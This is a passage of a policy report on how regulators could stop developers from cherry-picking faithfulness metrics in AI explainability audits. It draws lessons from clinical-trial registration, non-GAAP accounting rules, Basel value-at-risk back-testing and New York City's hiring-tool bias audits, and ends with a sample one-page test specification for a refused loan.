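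The AI Act is harder to apply when a language model only rewords another model's reasons. If the provider of a credit-scoring system supplies the language model as an interpretation tool, Articles 13 and 14 should cover it. If the bank adds its own language model, the provider can argue that it is not responsible for the text, though the bank would still be responsible for any explanation it owed the applicant under Article 86. An auditor would also have to check whether the attributions match the scoring model and whether the language model's text matches the attributions, and the explanation would have to pass both checks.

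In medicine, language models strengthen the incentive to use a convincing explanation to keep software outside FDA review, because they can easily write a fluent rationale for every patient.

Regulation B narrows the choice of test. It prohibits lenders from omitting a principal reason, so the hint test fits, because it looks for an influence that the explanation left out. The test that replaces the reasoning with dots is much less relevant, since a notice must describe the factors behind a refusal whether or not the model needed to write them down first. But a lender could still choose the hints and the judge.

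## What happened when other regulators fixed the measure in advance?

When regulators in other fields limited the choice of measure, selective reporting became easier to detect but did not stop. Medical researchers, listed companies, banks and New York employers still had some choices that the rules did not cover. Banks faced the strictest check, because their risk estimates could be compared with actual trading losses within a day.

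### Clinical trials

A heart drug trial can measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and dozens of other outcomes. The primary outcome is the one used to judge whether the drug worked. If researchers can choose it after seeing the results, chance alone will often give them a favourable one. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry where researchers declare the primary outcome before they have results. Many leading journals later made advance registration a condition of publication.

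*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

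The later trials' other results are the most direct evidence that registration mattered. Twelve of the 25 trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure that was not the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to report that measure as the primary outcome, the success rate might have been similar to the rate before 2000.

But registration began for every trial in the study at about the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused it. They found that placebo use hardly changed (60% of trials before, 64% after), which counts against the idea that newer drugs were tested against stronger alternatives. They could not rule out that better routine heart care had left less room for improvement, or that the institute's closer involvement in later trials had affected the results.

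Differences in what the trials measured do not explain the drop either. The earlier trials tended to have primary outcomes that were easier to improve, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery (16 of 30, compared with four of the later 25). But the study's tables also show a drop among the trials that counted deaths or events such as heart attacks, from a benefit in seven of 14 before 2000 to one of 21 after. The 8% figure may still be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* looked at 120 very large trials and found that 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

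Registration works only if someone compares the published paper with the registered plan. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They found undeclared changes or omissions in 58 (87%). The papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes that researchers had specified in advance and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new. All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that forbids this.

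The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. Two journals rejected every letter. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching was acceptable if it didn't affect a trial's main results. Some editors considered full trial protocols more reliable than registry entries, but only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol that predated the trial.

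The editors' concern about severity was reasonable, because the count of 58 treats a missing minor outcome the same as a missing primary one. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a primary outcome. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* notes that the project did not separate the two kinds of outcome, although the 2019 paper does. The project also did not judge whether each switch made the treatment look better. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found that switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials where researchers could check.

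The standard allows researchers to change an outcome if they declare the change and give a reason, which lets readers discount late additions. Goldacre and colleagues added two measures to their own study and said they had not planned them. In the trials that Goldacre's team checked, researchers declared only about 14% of the outcomes they had added.

### Company accounts

US companies must report profit under standard accounting rules, but many also publish their own figure, which leaves out costs they consider unrepresentative. For example, a company that loses $20 million under the standard rules can announce an "adjusted profit" of $30 million by leaving out $35 million of restructuring costs and $15 million of pay in shares. By the late 1990s, companies often put such figures first in their announcements, and investors had trouble working out what each one excluded.

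After the Enron scandal, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to write rules on these figures, and the rules took effect in 2003. A listed company can still publish its own measure, but it must also give the most directly comparable standard measure and a reconciliation, which lists each difference between the two. The company in the example would have to show the $20 million loss and the two costs that turn it into a profit. In official filings and earnings releases, the standard figure must be at least as prominent as the company's own.

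*SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting* (Kolev, Marquardt and McVay, 2008) found that the costs companies excluded became less likely to recur after the SEC intervened, which suggests that companies were leaving out fewer ordinary running costs. The companies that stopped publishing their own figures had tended to make the least justifiable exclusions. But the study also found signs that some companies had adapted by relabelling recurring costs as "special items", which are easier to exclude.

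The rules let companies decide what their own measures exclude, and almost all large US companies now publish at least one such measure. In 2016 SEC staff warned that leaving out normal, recurring cash costs could mislead investors. A reconciliation lets a careful reader undo the adjustments, but companies can still present their preferred figure to less careful readers.

### Bank trading risk

Banks must hold capital against losses on the securities they trade. By the mid-1990s large banks were estimating these losses with their own models, usually as "value at risk", the loss a portfolio is expected to exceed on only a stated share of days. The result depends heavily on that share. If returns follow a bell curve, a bank that reports the loss it expects to exceed on one day in 20 will give a figure about 29% lower than if it used one day in 100 for the same portfolio.

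In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, let banks use their own models but fixed what the models had to estimate. Every bank had to use value at risk at a 99% confidence level, meaning a loss exceeded on one day in 100, and to calculate its capital over a ten-day holding period. The committee also fixed a back-test, which compares each day's estimate with the next day's result over about 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions, days when the loss exceeds the estimate. The number of exceptions determined how much capital the bank needed:

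| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 |

A bank that chose a model understating its risk would hold less capital at first, but it would have to hold more if its losses kept exceeding the model's estimates.

The penalties seem to have made some banks more cautious. *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) examined 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest commercial banks. Accurate estimates would have produced about 74 exceptions, but there were only two. The banks were overstating their risk, which is the opposite of what we would expect from metric shopping. But that evidence comes from calm years. In the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, several large international banks had far more exceptions than their models implied.

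The back-test has statistical limits too. An accurate model has an 11% chance of landing in the yellow or red zone through bad luck. A model that underestimates risk, so that losses exceed its estimate on two days in 100 instead of one, has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. Value at risk also does not measure how large the worst losses will be. The Basel Committee has since switched to the average loss on the worst days for setting capital, but it kept value at risk for back-tests because value at risk is easier to check.

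A bank can also lower its reported value at risk by changing the model. In January 2012 JPMorgan adopted a new model for a portfolio of credit derivatives that had been breaching its risk limit. The reported figure roughly halved, and the breach ended. The portfolio went on to lose more than $6 billion. The losses exposed the mistake within months, and the bank returned to the old model in May.

### Hiring tools in New York City

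New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest of the four cases to an explainability audit, because it requires an audit of an AI system and fixes the formula. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

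The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

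Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets this test, and outsiders cannot check. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

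Some employers may also be withholding bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet auditors had told researchers in a related study that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8. *Null Compliance* suggests that withholding a bad result may be less expensive than publishing it. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected candidate bring a much more expensive discrimination claim.

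Published results look less uniformly favourable in a larger study. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits that employers had published up to November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Most individual ratios could still be above 0.8, since each audit reports many.

The same study found that a simple formula still left auditors room to differ. By definition, no impact ratio can exceed 1, because the group with the highest rate is the comparison. Yet 54% of the audits reported a ratio above 1, mainly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

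| Group | Selection rate | Compared with the highest group | Compared with white applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40% | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Black | 32% | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Pacific Islander | 60% | 1.00 | 1.50 |

If white applicants are the comparison group, the ratio for Black applicants rises from 0.53 to 0.80, which meets the customary threshold. The law lets an auditor exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so an auditor could get 0.80 here by excluding Pacific Islanders, without breaking any rule.

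Auditors can also choose the data. They may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, or use test data if there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used randomly generated scores and another whose test data gave every group the same selection rate. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Under the extreme assumption that all the applicants with missing data belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. Under a milder assumption, the share was 28%.

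For tools that score candidates, the city requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median, a measure that may not match how employers use the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the top 20 scorers are all men and the employer interviews only them, no woman gets an interview. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, who work for a firm that sells such audits, argued in *Local Law 144* (2023), before the law took effect, that this measure could not reliably detect bias. An earlier draft of the rules had compared average scores, which they also considered unreliable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also leave open whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

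Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's first two years of enforcement. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state's auditors also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department. Cunningham and Witt (2026) add in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department had made too little use of the city's technical experts.

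The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since become more aggressive in general, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale. Connecticut has drawn on the New York law for rules that take effect in October 2027. Cunningham and Witt note that these rules will require employers to give notices but will not require bias audits.

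### The same formula on chosen data

Even when the formula is fixed, a developer can still search for data on which it gives a good result. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, call this discrimination-hacking, or d-hacking. They trained four types of model on home loan data from Boston, using software meant to reduce the gap between the rates at which the models selected men and women. They repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets, using the same formula each time.

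| Model type | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on the split that most favoured logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.08% | 6.74% |
| Decision tree | 10.61% | 12.79% |
| Random forest | 9.47% | 10.92% |
| Support vector machine | 9.01% | 8.40% |

Logistic regression was the least fair model on average, by a factor of about two. On a set of German credit data, its fairness gap averaged 9.22% but was 0.80% on its best split, so a lender that reported only that split could present the model as the fairest.

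Choosing where to test can have a similar effect. When Black and colleagues trained and tested logistic regression on loans from Boston's Suffolk County, the gap was 8.69%. On loans from a more rural area nearby, the same model had a gap of 30.63%. These experiments show that d-hacking is possible, but they don't show that any company has done it. As with metric shopping, a developer could do it accidentally by testing once and trusting the result. Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run.

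### What carries over to explanations

The four cases differ in whether anyone can later observe the quantity that the measure is supposed to capture:

| Case | What the rule fixed | What stayed open | Can anyone observe the quantity later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | The researchers' own choice of outcome, before the results | Which outcome to declare | Yes. Researchers count the outcome, and a second trial can check the finding |
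| Company accounts | A standard figure beside the company's own | What the company's own figure excludes | Partly. Cash flows become known, but "underlying" profit remains a judgement |
| Bank trading risk | The measure, confidence level and back-test | The model | Yes, on the next trading day |
| Hiring tools | The ratio | The data, the comparison group and whether the law applies | Partly. An employer can count whom it selects, but not how well the people it rejected would have done |

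Explanations are harder to check than any of these, because no later event shows whether a stated reason was the true one. Rerunning the model shows how it responds to a given change, but not which change the explanation should have predicted.

The Basel approach of fixing the test and leaving the method free therefore only partly carries over. A supervisor could let lenders use any explanation method, then check the explanations against the model on applicants the developer had not seen. This would catch a developer that had tuned its explanations to a convenient sample. It would also be more exact than a bank's back-test, because the auditor can rerun the model as often as needed. However, it could only show that the explanations pass the chosen test. In banking, losses eventually showed that value at risk was a poor guide to the worst days, and regulators changed the measure. But a poor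 faithfulness metric could stay in use for years without anything going visibly wrong.

Registration carries over better to explainability audits because it does not depend on knowing the true answer. A dated record of the planned test lets an outsider check whether the developer reported that test, even if nobody can prove it was the best choice. The COMPare project shows that such a record is of little use unless someone has the time and authority to act on it. Its researchers needed one to seven hours per trial, and journals never published most of the corrections they submitted. A supervisor with access to the technical file and the power to demand missing results would be better placed than a team writing letters to editors.

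The accounting rule would let developers report a flattering score but limit the harm, since readers would always see a common figure beside it. However, the rule depends on a standard measure. Accountants had agreed on how to calculate profit long before the SEC required companies to show it beside their own figures, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness.

Local Law 144 shows the risk of fixing only the formula. A rule that did the same for a faithfulness score would not define the baseline, the sample of applicants or which systems need a test. New York also made publishing bad results risky for employers, but let them decide whether they had to publish.

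## What could regulators define, and what would it cost?

Regulators could define which claims an explanation must contain, how developers record and report their tests, and which controls those tests include. None of this requires agreement on a single best metric, and most of the cost would probably be staff time. A pass mark is harder to defend because it requires some agreement on the metric and gives developers a target to optimise for.

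The table lists seven possible commitments, from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Commitment | Shopping it stops | What it leaves open | Who bears most of the cost | Risk of optimising for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State what the explanation claims, and for whom | Switching to another claim after seeing the scores | Every setting of the test | Developer | Very low |
| 2. Disclose the full specification | Hiding a convenient baseline, sample or combining rule | Choosing the settings after seeing the scores | Developer | Low |
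| 3. Record the plan before testing and report every variant tried | Reporting only the best of several runs | Private trial runs, or a poor plan | Developer, and the supervisor who reads the record | Low |
| 4. Report a small fixed set of metrics beside any chosen one | Showing only the favourable metric | Any setting the rule does not fix | Developer, and the regulator that picks the set | Moderate |
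| 5. Include controls | Picking a metric that almost any explanation passes | Faults that appear only in the real model | Whoever builds the control models | Moderate, if developers know the controls |
| 6. Let the assessor choose the metric or hold back test cases | Choosing the metric, or tuning explanations to a known sample | Shopping for a lenient assessor | Assessor, paid by the developer or the public | Low, while the test stays hidden |
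| 7. Set a threshold | Presenting a poor score as good enough | How the developer produced the score | Developers that fail, and their customers | High |

### Stating the claim

A bank that gives "too many recent inquiries" as its reason for refusing credit could mean that fewer inquiries would have lowered the risk score most (closer to comprehensiveness) or that the inquiries were enough for a refusal (closer to sufficiency). A bank that has committed to one meaning cannot switch to the other metric after a disappointing result.

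*Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to write such rules. Over seven weeks, a sociology student drafted policies on explanations and a computer science student tried to comply with them. The computer science student also looked for loopholes by designing deliberately bad models whose explanations would still meet the policy. One draft asked for "confidence" scores, which could have meant several things. A later draft told developers to follow "industry best practices", but the engineers knew of no agreed practice. Another limited explanations to three lines of 12-point type, which was too short for an adequate explanation. The better drafts named the audience and purpose of each explanation. The team concluded that whoever writes such a rule must decide at the same time what would count as evidence of compliance.

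This was one small team working with public datasets, so its experience is only suggestive. The team also found that it could recognise bad explanations before it could agree on what a good one was, and it speculated that regulators could do the same. That would give little protection against unfaithful explanations. The bad explanation it describes stated plainly that a sepsis prediction model ignored age in patients under 50, and a false explanation that sounded sensible would have been harder to catch.

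### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that providers state the claim directly to the person who receives the explanation. Their explanation card adds plain instructions on what the reader can and cannot conclude. To build a card, the provider works out how the model behaves around the case in question, then turns the results into sentences, which software can do with a template.

Their loan card explains a refusal by a decision tree trained on German credit data. Its advice to an applicant without savings is to open a savings account and put in 100 Deutschmarks. The advice also holds for larger amounts, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. Similar applicants younger than 26.5 would get the same advice.

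A decision tree sorts all possible applicants into boxes and gives everyone in a box the same outcome, so the provider can read these limits from the edges of the box. In general, a counterfactual is stable if there are limits l and u on either side of it between which the model's score f(x) never falls below the approval threshold t:

f(x) ≥ t for every x between l and u

Günther and colleagues prove that if the model could be any continuous function, a counterfactual with no stable region around either itself or the original applicant is uninformative about how the model treats other cases. A counterfactual with a stable region is informative, but the region may be too small to help anyone. The card gives the region's size, so the applicant can judge whether it is large enough to be useful.

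They also designed a card for a doctor using SHAP. The doctor sees that a 43-year-old patient's age lowers the model's score for heart disease, with a SHAP value of −0.22, and that the value for a 53-year-old is about zero. This does not mean that the model would give the same patient a higher score at 53. In one of their examples, the SHAP values rose with age while the prediction for the patient fell, because the contributions of other inputs changed as well. The card therefore plots a band showing how far the predictions for the 50 most similar patients move when each one's age is varied. A wide band is a warning not to assume that the patient's score would rise with age.

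This guarantee is weaker than the one for the decision tree, because the band covers only those 50 patients. Günther and colleagues also prove a more general result. If each SHAP value has an average variance of at most ε once its own input is known, a sum of one-input effects matches the model with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs the limit is 100 times ε, so the result is useful only when ε is very small.

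Günther and colleagues suggest that cards could help providers meet Article 13 of the AI Act, and that deployers could use them to prepare the explanations that Article 86 requires. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the EU standards that could confirm the one about Article 13 are unfinished. The researchers leave user studies to future work, so it is unclear whether applicants would understand the cards.

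A card limits metric shopping because it replaces a score with a statement that a supervisor can check by running the model on cases inside the stated limits. But the provider still chooses the counterfactual and could search for one with a large region. Exact limits are also much easier to find for a decision tree than for a neural network, where the provider might have to estimate them from test cases.

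### Putting the whole test on record

Even a setting that looks like a technical detail can change which explanation method wins. Suppose a lender tests two methods on two refused applicants by replacing the inputs that each method names and measuring how far the predicted risk of default falls:

| | First applicant | Second applicant | Average fall in probability | Average fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
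| Method X | 50% to 30% | 98% to 97% | 10.5 points | 0.63 |
| Method Y | 50% to 40% | 98% to 92% | 8 points | 0.93 |

With the same metric, baseline and applicants, Method X scores better if the lender measures risk as a probability, and Method Y scores better if it uses log-odds. A specification that omits the scale is therefore incomplete.

It should also state which cases the developer left out, because a developer could otherwise raise its score by dropping applicants with missing data or unusual combinations of inputs. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a report on a seminar about evaluating explanations, lists coverage among the most important measures for audits, meaning that the explanations should cover as many cases as possible.

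Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting the specification together with its justification. This would require little beyond the time to write it. A bank that used a 75th-percentile reference applicant, for example, would have to explain why. The specification describes the test, not the model's weights, and a confidential technical file would protect the sensitive parts for developers who may worry about trade secrets.

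Even with disclosure rules, a developer can try ten specifications and fully describe only the one that scores best. If the record includes all ten, a supervisor can adjust for the number of attempts. For ten independent tests, lowering each test's chance of passing a worthless explanation from 5% to 0.5% keeps the chance that at least one passes it at about 5%.

A rule that requires developers to report every variant must define "variant". Engineers may run a test hundreds of times while fixing bugs, and a log of every run would make the important ones hard to find. The rule could cover every run that produced a faithfulness score for a model the developer was considering for release, and software could log those runs automatically.

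Private trial runs are harder to prevent. Fresh data would help, because if the plan says that the sample will come from applicants refused in the next three months, nobody can have tested the explanations on them already. A developer could still use a private trial to learn which metric tends to favour its method. Experience with clinical trials also shows that a record is of little use unless someone compares it with the final report.

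### Common metrics

If every developer reported the same few metrics, a flattering score would never appear alone. Shanklin and colleagues sort the eight metrics they studied into three groups. One group tests whether attributions predict changes in the output, another tests whether the output depends on the named inputs, and the third tests whether the named inputs support the output on their own. A regulator could require one metric from each group, which would give readers more information than three similar metrics.

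In credit, comparing comprehensiveness with sufficiency can also show when inputs interact. If the inputs do not interact, and the tester uses log-odds and the same baseline for both metrics, the two scores for any notice add up to the gap between the applicant and the baseline, so both metrics rank notices of equal length in the same order. In the earlier example of a joint penalty for short credit history and high utilisation, the gap was 9.5. The notice naming delinquency and utilisation scored 7.0 and 6.5, which add up to 13.5. The total exceeds the gap by 4 because both scores include the joint effect. An auditor could use such mismatches to find the notices that need human judgement, but averaging the two scores would hide them.

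Critics can fairly object that the science is too immature for a fixed set of metrics. One participant in the seminar reported by Stumpf and colleagues had found nearly 250 properties proposed in 160 publications for evaluating explanations, and the seminar's report says that fidelity (its preferred word for faithfulness) is still hard to formalise. Standards change slowly, so a metric chosen now could stay in the standard after researchers lose confidence in it.

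This is a strong argument against a single compulsory metric with a permanent pass mark, but a much weaker one against a dated plan and a full record, which will be useful whichever metrics researchers prefer. A common set of metrics could expire after a few years unless the regulator renewed it, and developers could report newer metrics beside it in the meantime. If regulators wait for the science to mature, each developer will choose a metric from the same immature science while having an interest in the result.

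Another objection is that different settings justify different metrics. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right specification depends on the explanation's form, purposes and governing rules. A doctor checking a diagnosis and a borrower disputing a refusal may need their explanations tested differently. This rules out a single set of metrics for all sectors, but it does not justify a different set for every developer. Two US lenders that refuse similar applicants, for example, owe them the same kind of notice for the same purposes. Seth and Sankarapu call for benchmarks specific to sectors such as healthcare and finance.

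The setting will not determine every choice, such as how a credit notice should treat joint effects. That is a policy decision, and a regulator that consults the public has a better claim to make it than a lender does.

### Controls

Controls test the metric as well as the explanation. A score of 0.87 means little if random explanations average 0.85. For credit notices, an auditor can often score every alternative instead of a random sample. A lender that picks four reasons from ten has only 210 possible notices, so the auditor can see exactly where the real one ranks.

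A developer can also test its explanation method on a model whose workings are known, such as an artificial scorecard the regulator builds. But knowing how a model works is not always enough to determine the reasons for a decision. In the joint-penalty example, everything is known, and sensible metrics still rank different notices as best. The control cases should therefore have the same answer under every reasonable interpretation, as with an applicant for whom one factor accounts for nearly the whole gap.

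A method that fails such an easy test is probably unfit for use, but one that passes may still fail on a complicated model. Seth and Sankarapu list reliance on synthetic data as a drawback of the OpenXAI benchmarks. Developers could also tune their methods to a published control, so the regulator would have to keep replacing it.

### Letting someone else choose

If an assessor picks the metric after the developer has finalised the explanations, the developer loses most of the opportunity to shop for a favourable one. Withholding the test cases also prevents the developer from tuning the explanations to them. A US bank's validators could do both now. In the EU, most providers of high-risk systems outside medicine have no outside assessor, so a supervisor would have to do this, perhaps for a few firms each year. Developers who hire their own assessors may shop for a lenient one instead.

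The assessor still has to decide what to ask. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies this decision with an economic model of a regulator and a lender whose aims partly conflict. (Blattner and Spiess also ran FinRegLab's comparison of credit explanation tools.) The regulator cannot follow a lending model with hundreds of inputs, so it sees only a linear regression of that model's predictions on a few inputs. The lender must make the regression match what the regulator wants, but can otherwise design the lending model to suit itself.

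In one of their examples, a company worries that a manager's hiring algorithm will disadvantage women. The algorithm considers only whether applicants have a degree and whether they have gaps in their employment. Half of the applicants have degrees and fewer than half have gaps, so if the algorithm weights both equally, the degree explains more of the variation in scores. An explanation that summarises the algorithm's average behaviour would therefore focus on the degree. If men and women differ in their employment gaps rather than their degrees, the company would be checking the wrong input, and the manager could use gaps however they liked.

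Blattner and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best explanation for the regulator is the one that best captures how its aims differ from the lender's. If the regulator is concerned about unequal approval rates, the explanation should use the inputs that best predict which group an applicant belongs to, even if other inputs predict default better.

A test of the idea used about 300,000 credit files and a simulated lender that predicted default on new credit cards from 518 variables. Without regulation, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. The difference fell to 0.9 points when the regulator set limits on an explanation of average behaviour, and almost to zero when it set them on an explanation aimed at group differences.

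Most of the improvement came from having any explanation that the regulator controlled, and targeting it well accounted for the rest. This is good evidence for letting the regulator choose the explanation, though it comes from a simulation in which the regulator knew how the lender's aims differed from its own. The explanations also described the whole model to a regulator, so the results are little help in deciding what reasons an individual applicant should receive.

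The study also suggests that optimising for a test is harmless when the test covers the regulator's concern. The simulated lender optimised for an explanation that did, so the regulator got what it wanted. A lender would optimise just as readily for a test that missed the regulator's concern, with less benefit to anyone else.

### Pass marks

A poor score may have no consequences unless a rule sets a passing standard. A fixed number is hard to justify, because a comprehensiveness score of 5.5 log-odds is impressive if the whole gap is 6 but poor if the gap is 20. A relative standard makes more sense, such as requiring the notice to score better than nearly all other notices of the same length.

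Lenders can also game a threshold. In the joint-penalty example, suppose the law required a comprehensiveness score of at least 8. No two-reason notice scores that high, but the lender could merge all four factors into one called "credit record". Replacing that factor would remove the whole gap of 9.5, so the notice would pass while telling the applicant almost nothing. Regulators who set a threshold would therefore also need a rule on how lenders group their factors. A rule that is easy to state can make explanations worse, as with the three-line limit that Nahar and colleagues tried and dropped.

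Some thresholds would be impossible to meet, because no complete ranking of correlated inputs can both be faithful to the model in use and stay the same after retraining. A regulator could avoid setting such a threshold by collecting scores for a year or two before choosing any pass mark. If it set the mark too high, lenders might switch to less accurate models, and some good borrowers would lose access to credit.

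### A one-page specification for a refused loan

All seven commitments fit on one page. The sample below is for the refused credit card applicant, whose predicted risk of default was 29.4% against a cut-off of 25%. It assumes the bank sorts its inputs into five factors and gives two reasons.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Replacing the inputs behind the two named reasons with those of applicants who only just qualified would lower the risk score more than doing so for any other two reasons |
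| Reader and purpose | The refused applicant, who may want to correct an error or improve a later application |
| Model and score | The version that made the decision; log-odds of default |
| Factors | Missed payments, credit history, recent inquiries, card utilisation, debt |
| Baseline | The 100 approved applicants closest to the cut-off, used one at a time, with the results averaged |
| Sample | This applicant, plus 1,000 people refused in the three months after the bank files this page, drawn by its validators |
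| Exclusions | None; the bank lists any applicant it could not test |
| Metrics | Comprehensiveness, with sufficiency and infidelity (one factor at a time) reported beside it |
| Combining rule | Share of applicants whose notice ranks first on comprehensiveness among the ten possible notices |
| Controls | A random notice for each applicant, and a scorecard with known points |
| Record | Dated before sampling, with every scored run on this model attached |
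| Pass mark | None in the first year, then 90%, with a validator reviewing every notice that does not rank first |

The 90% is a placeholder that a regulator would replace after seeing real scores. A random notice would rank first about 10% of the time.

Suppose that replacing each factor alone changes the applicant's log-odds as follows, and that the factors do not interact:

| Factor replaced | Change in log-odds |
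|---|---|
| Recent inquiries | −0.45 |
| Credit history | −0.10 |
| Card utilisation | −0.02 |
| Debt | +0.05 |
| Missed payments | +0.24 |

The last two changes are positive because this applicant has less debt and fewer missed payments than people who just qualify. Inquiries and credit history together lower the log-odds by 0.55, more than any other pair, so a notice naming them ranks first. The Wells Fargo comparison with a much stronger applicant gave the same two reasons but put credit history first. A notice limited to one reason would therefore give a different reason depending on the baseline.

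The claim in the specification reflects a policy judgement that helping applicants takes priority over exposing discrimination. A regulator more concerned about discrimination could add a separate test of the inputs that best predict a protected characteristic, following the approach of Blattner and colleagues. Comprehensiveness handles some joint effects badly, so the validators should look at any notice for which sufficiency gives a different result.

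The computing would be cheap. Switching five factors gives 32 combinations, so testing 1,000 applicants against 100 baseline cases takes about 3.2 million runs, which a small neural network can finish in minutes. A larger lender with twenty factors would have more than a million combinations for each applicant and baseline case, so it would have to test a selection of them. The validators' time would probably cost more than the computing. Small lenders that buy their models could share the expense if the vendor wrote the specification once and each lender supplied its own sample.

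### Simpler models or direct tests instead

Some critics would avoid the problem by requiring models that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made this case for high-stakes decisions in a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. An explanation that matched a complicated model perfectly would be as complicated as the model, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. An auditor can see what a readable model computes without a separate explanation.

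In Blattner and colleagues' model, restricting the lender to simple models helps the regulator only if the conflict between the lender's and regulator's aims is harder to describe in simple terms than the regulator's own ideal model. This condition did not hold in the credit data, where the simple model reduced the approval gap by only 1.0 percentage point and predicted default considerably less well than the regulated complex models. But their simple model was a linear regression on a few variables, and other readable models can be much more flexible, so the result is stronger evidence against requiring very simple models than against Rudin's position.

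Readable models would not remove all choice over explanations either. The two official methods for choosing reasons from a scorecard can produce different notices. Seth and Sankarapu write that some models presented as interpretable by design turned out not to give faithful explanations. A sensible compromise would be to exempt genuinely readable models from the common metrics and thresholds, but still require lenders to state how they choose their reasons. This would reward lenders for using simple models without banning complicated ones that serve borrowers better.

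Others would have regulators test what a model does and ignore its explanations. This approach is better for some purposes. To find out whether a model approves women less often than men, a regulator would do better to compare approval rates than to rely on any faithfulness score.

Judging a model by its real-world results is less reliable. Blattner and colleagues point out that high defaults may come from an excessively risky model or from a recession, and that the evidence arrives late. In an earlier draft, they add that a lender punished only for bad outcomes might protect itself by refusing every risky applicant. Even with a perfect test of the model's overall behaviour, a refused applicant would not learn what to correct. As long as the law gives individuals a right to reasons, someone has to check that those reasons are true.

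### Where the rules could go

In the EU, the first five commitments fit most naturally in a harmonised standard. Its unfinished part on transparency could require providers to state the claim, specification and testing record in their technical files, and standards for particular sectors could add metrics and controls. If the standards bodies fail to deliver an adequate standard, the AI Act allows the Commission to write common specifications. These also create a presumption of conformity, and a provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is equally good. Commission guidelines would be quicker, but they would not bind providers or create a presumption of conformity.

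These presumptions concern providers' duties, so none of them would cover Article 86, which binds deployers. Guidelines could still describe what makes a good explanation for an applicant. To give outside assessors a role in credit scoring, the Commission would have to use its power to extend their work.

Whichever route the EU takes, it will need expertise from developers, who have an interest in keeping their choices open. Nahar and colleagues warn that relying on company engineers to help write the rules risks giving industry too much influence. The European Ombudsman has requested greater openness, which would help outsiders see whether this happens.

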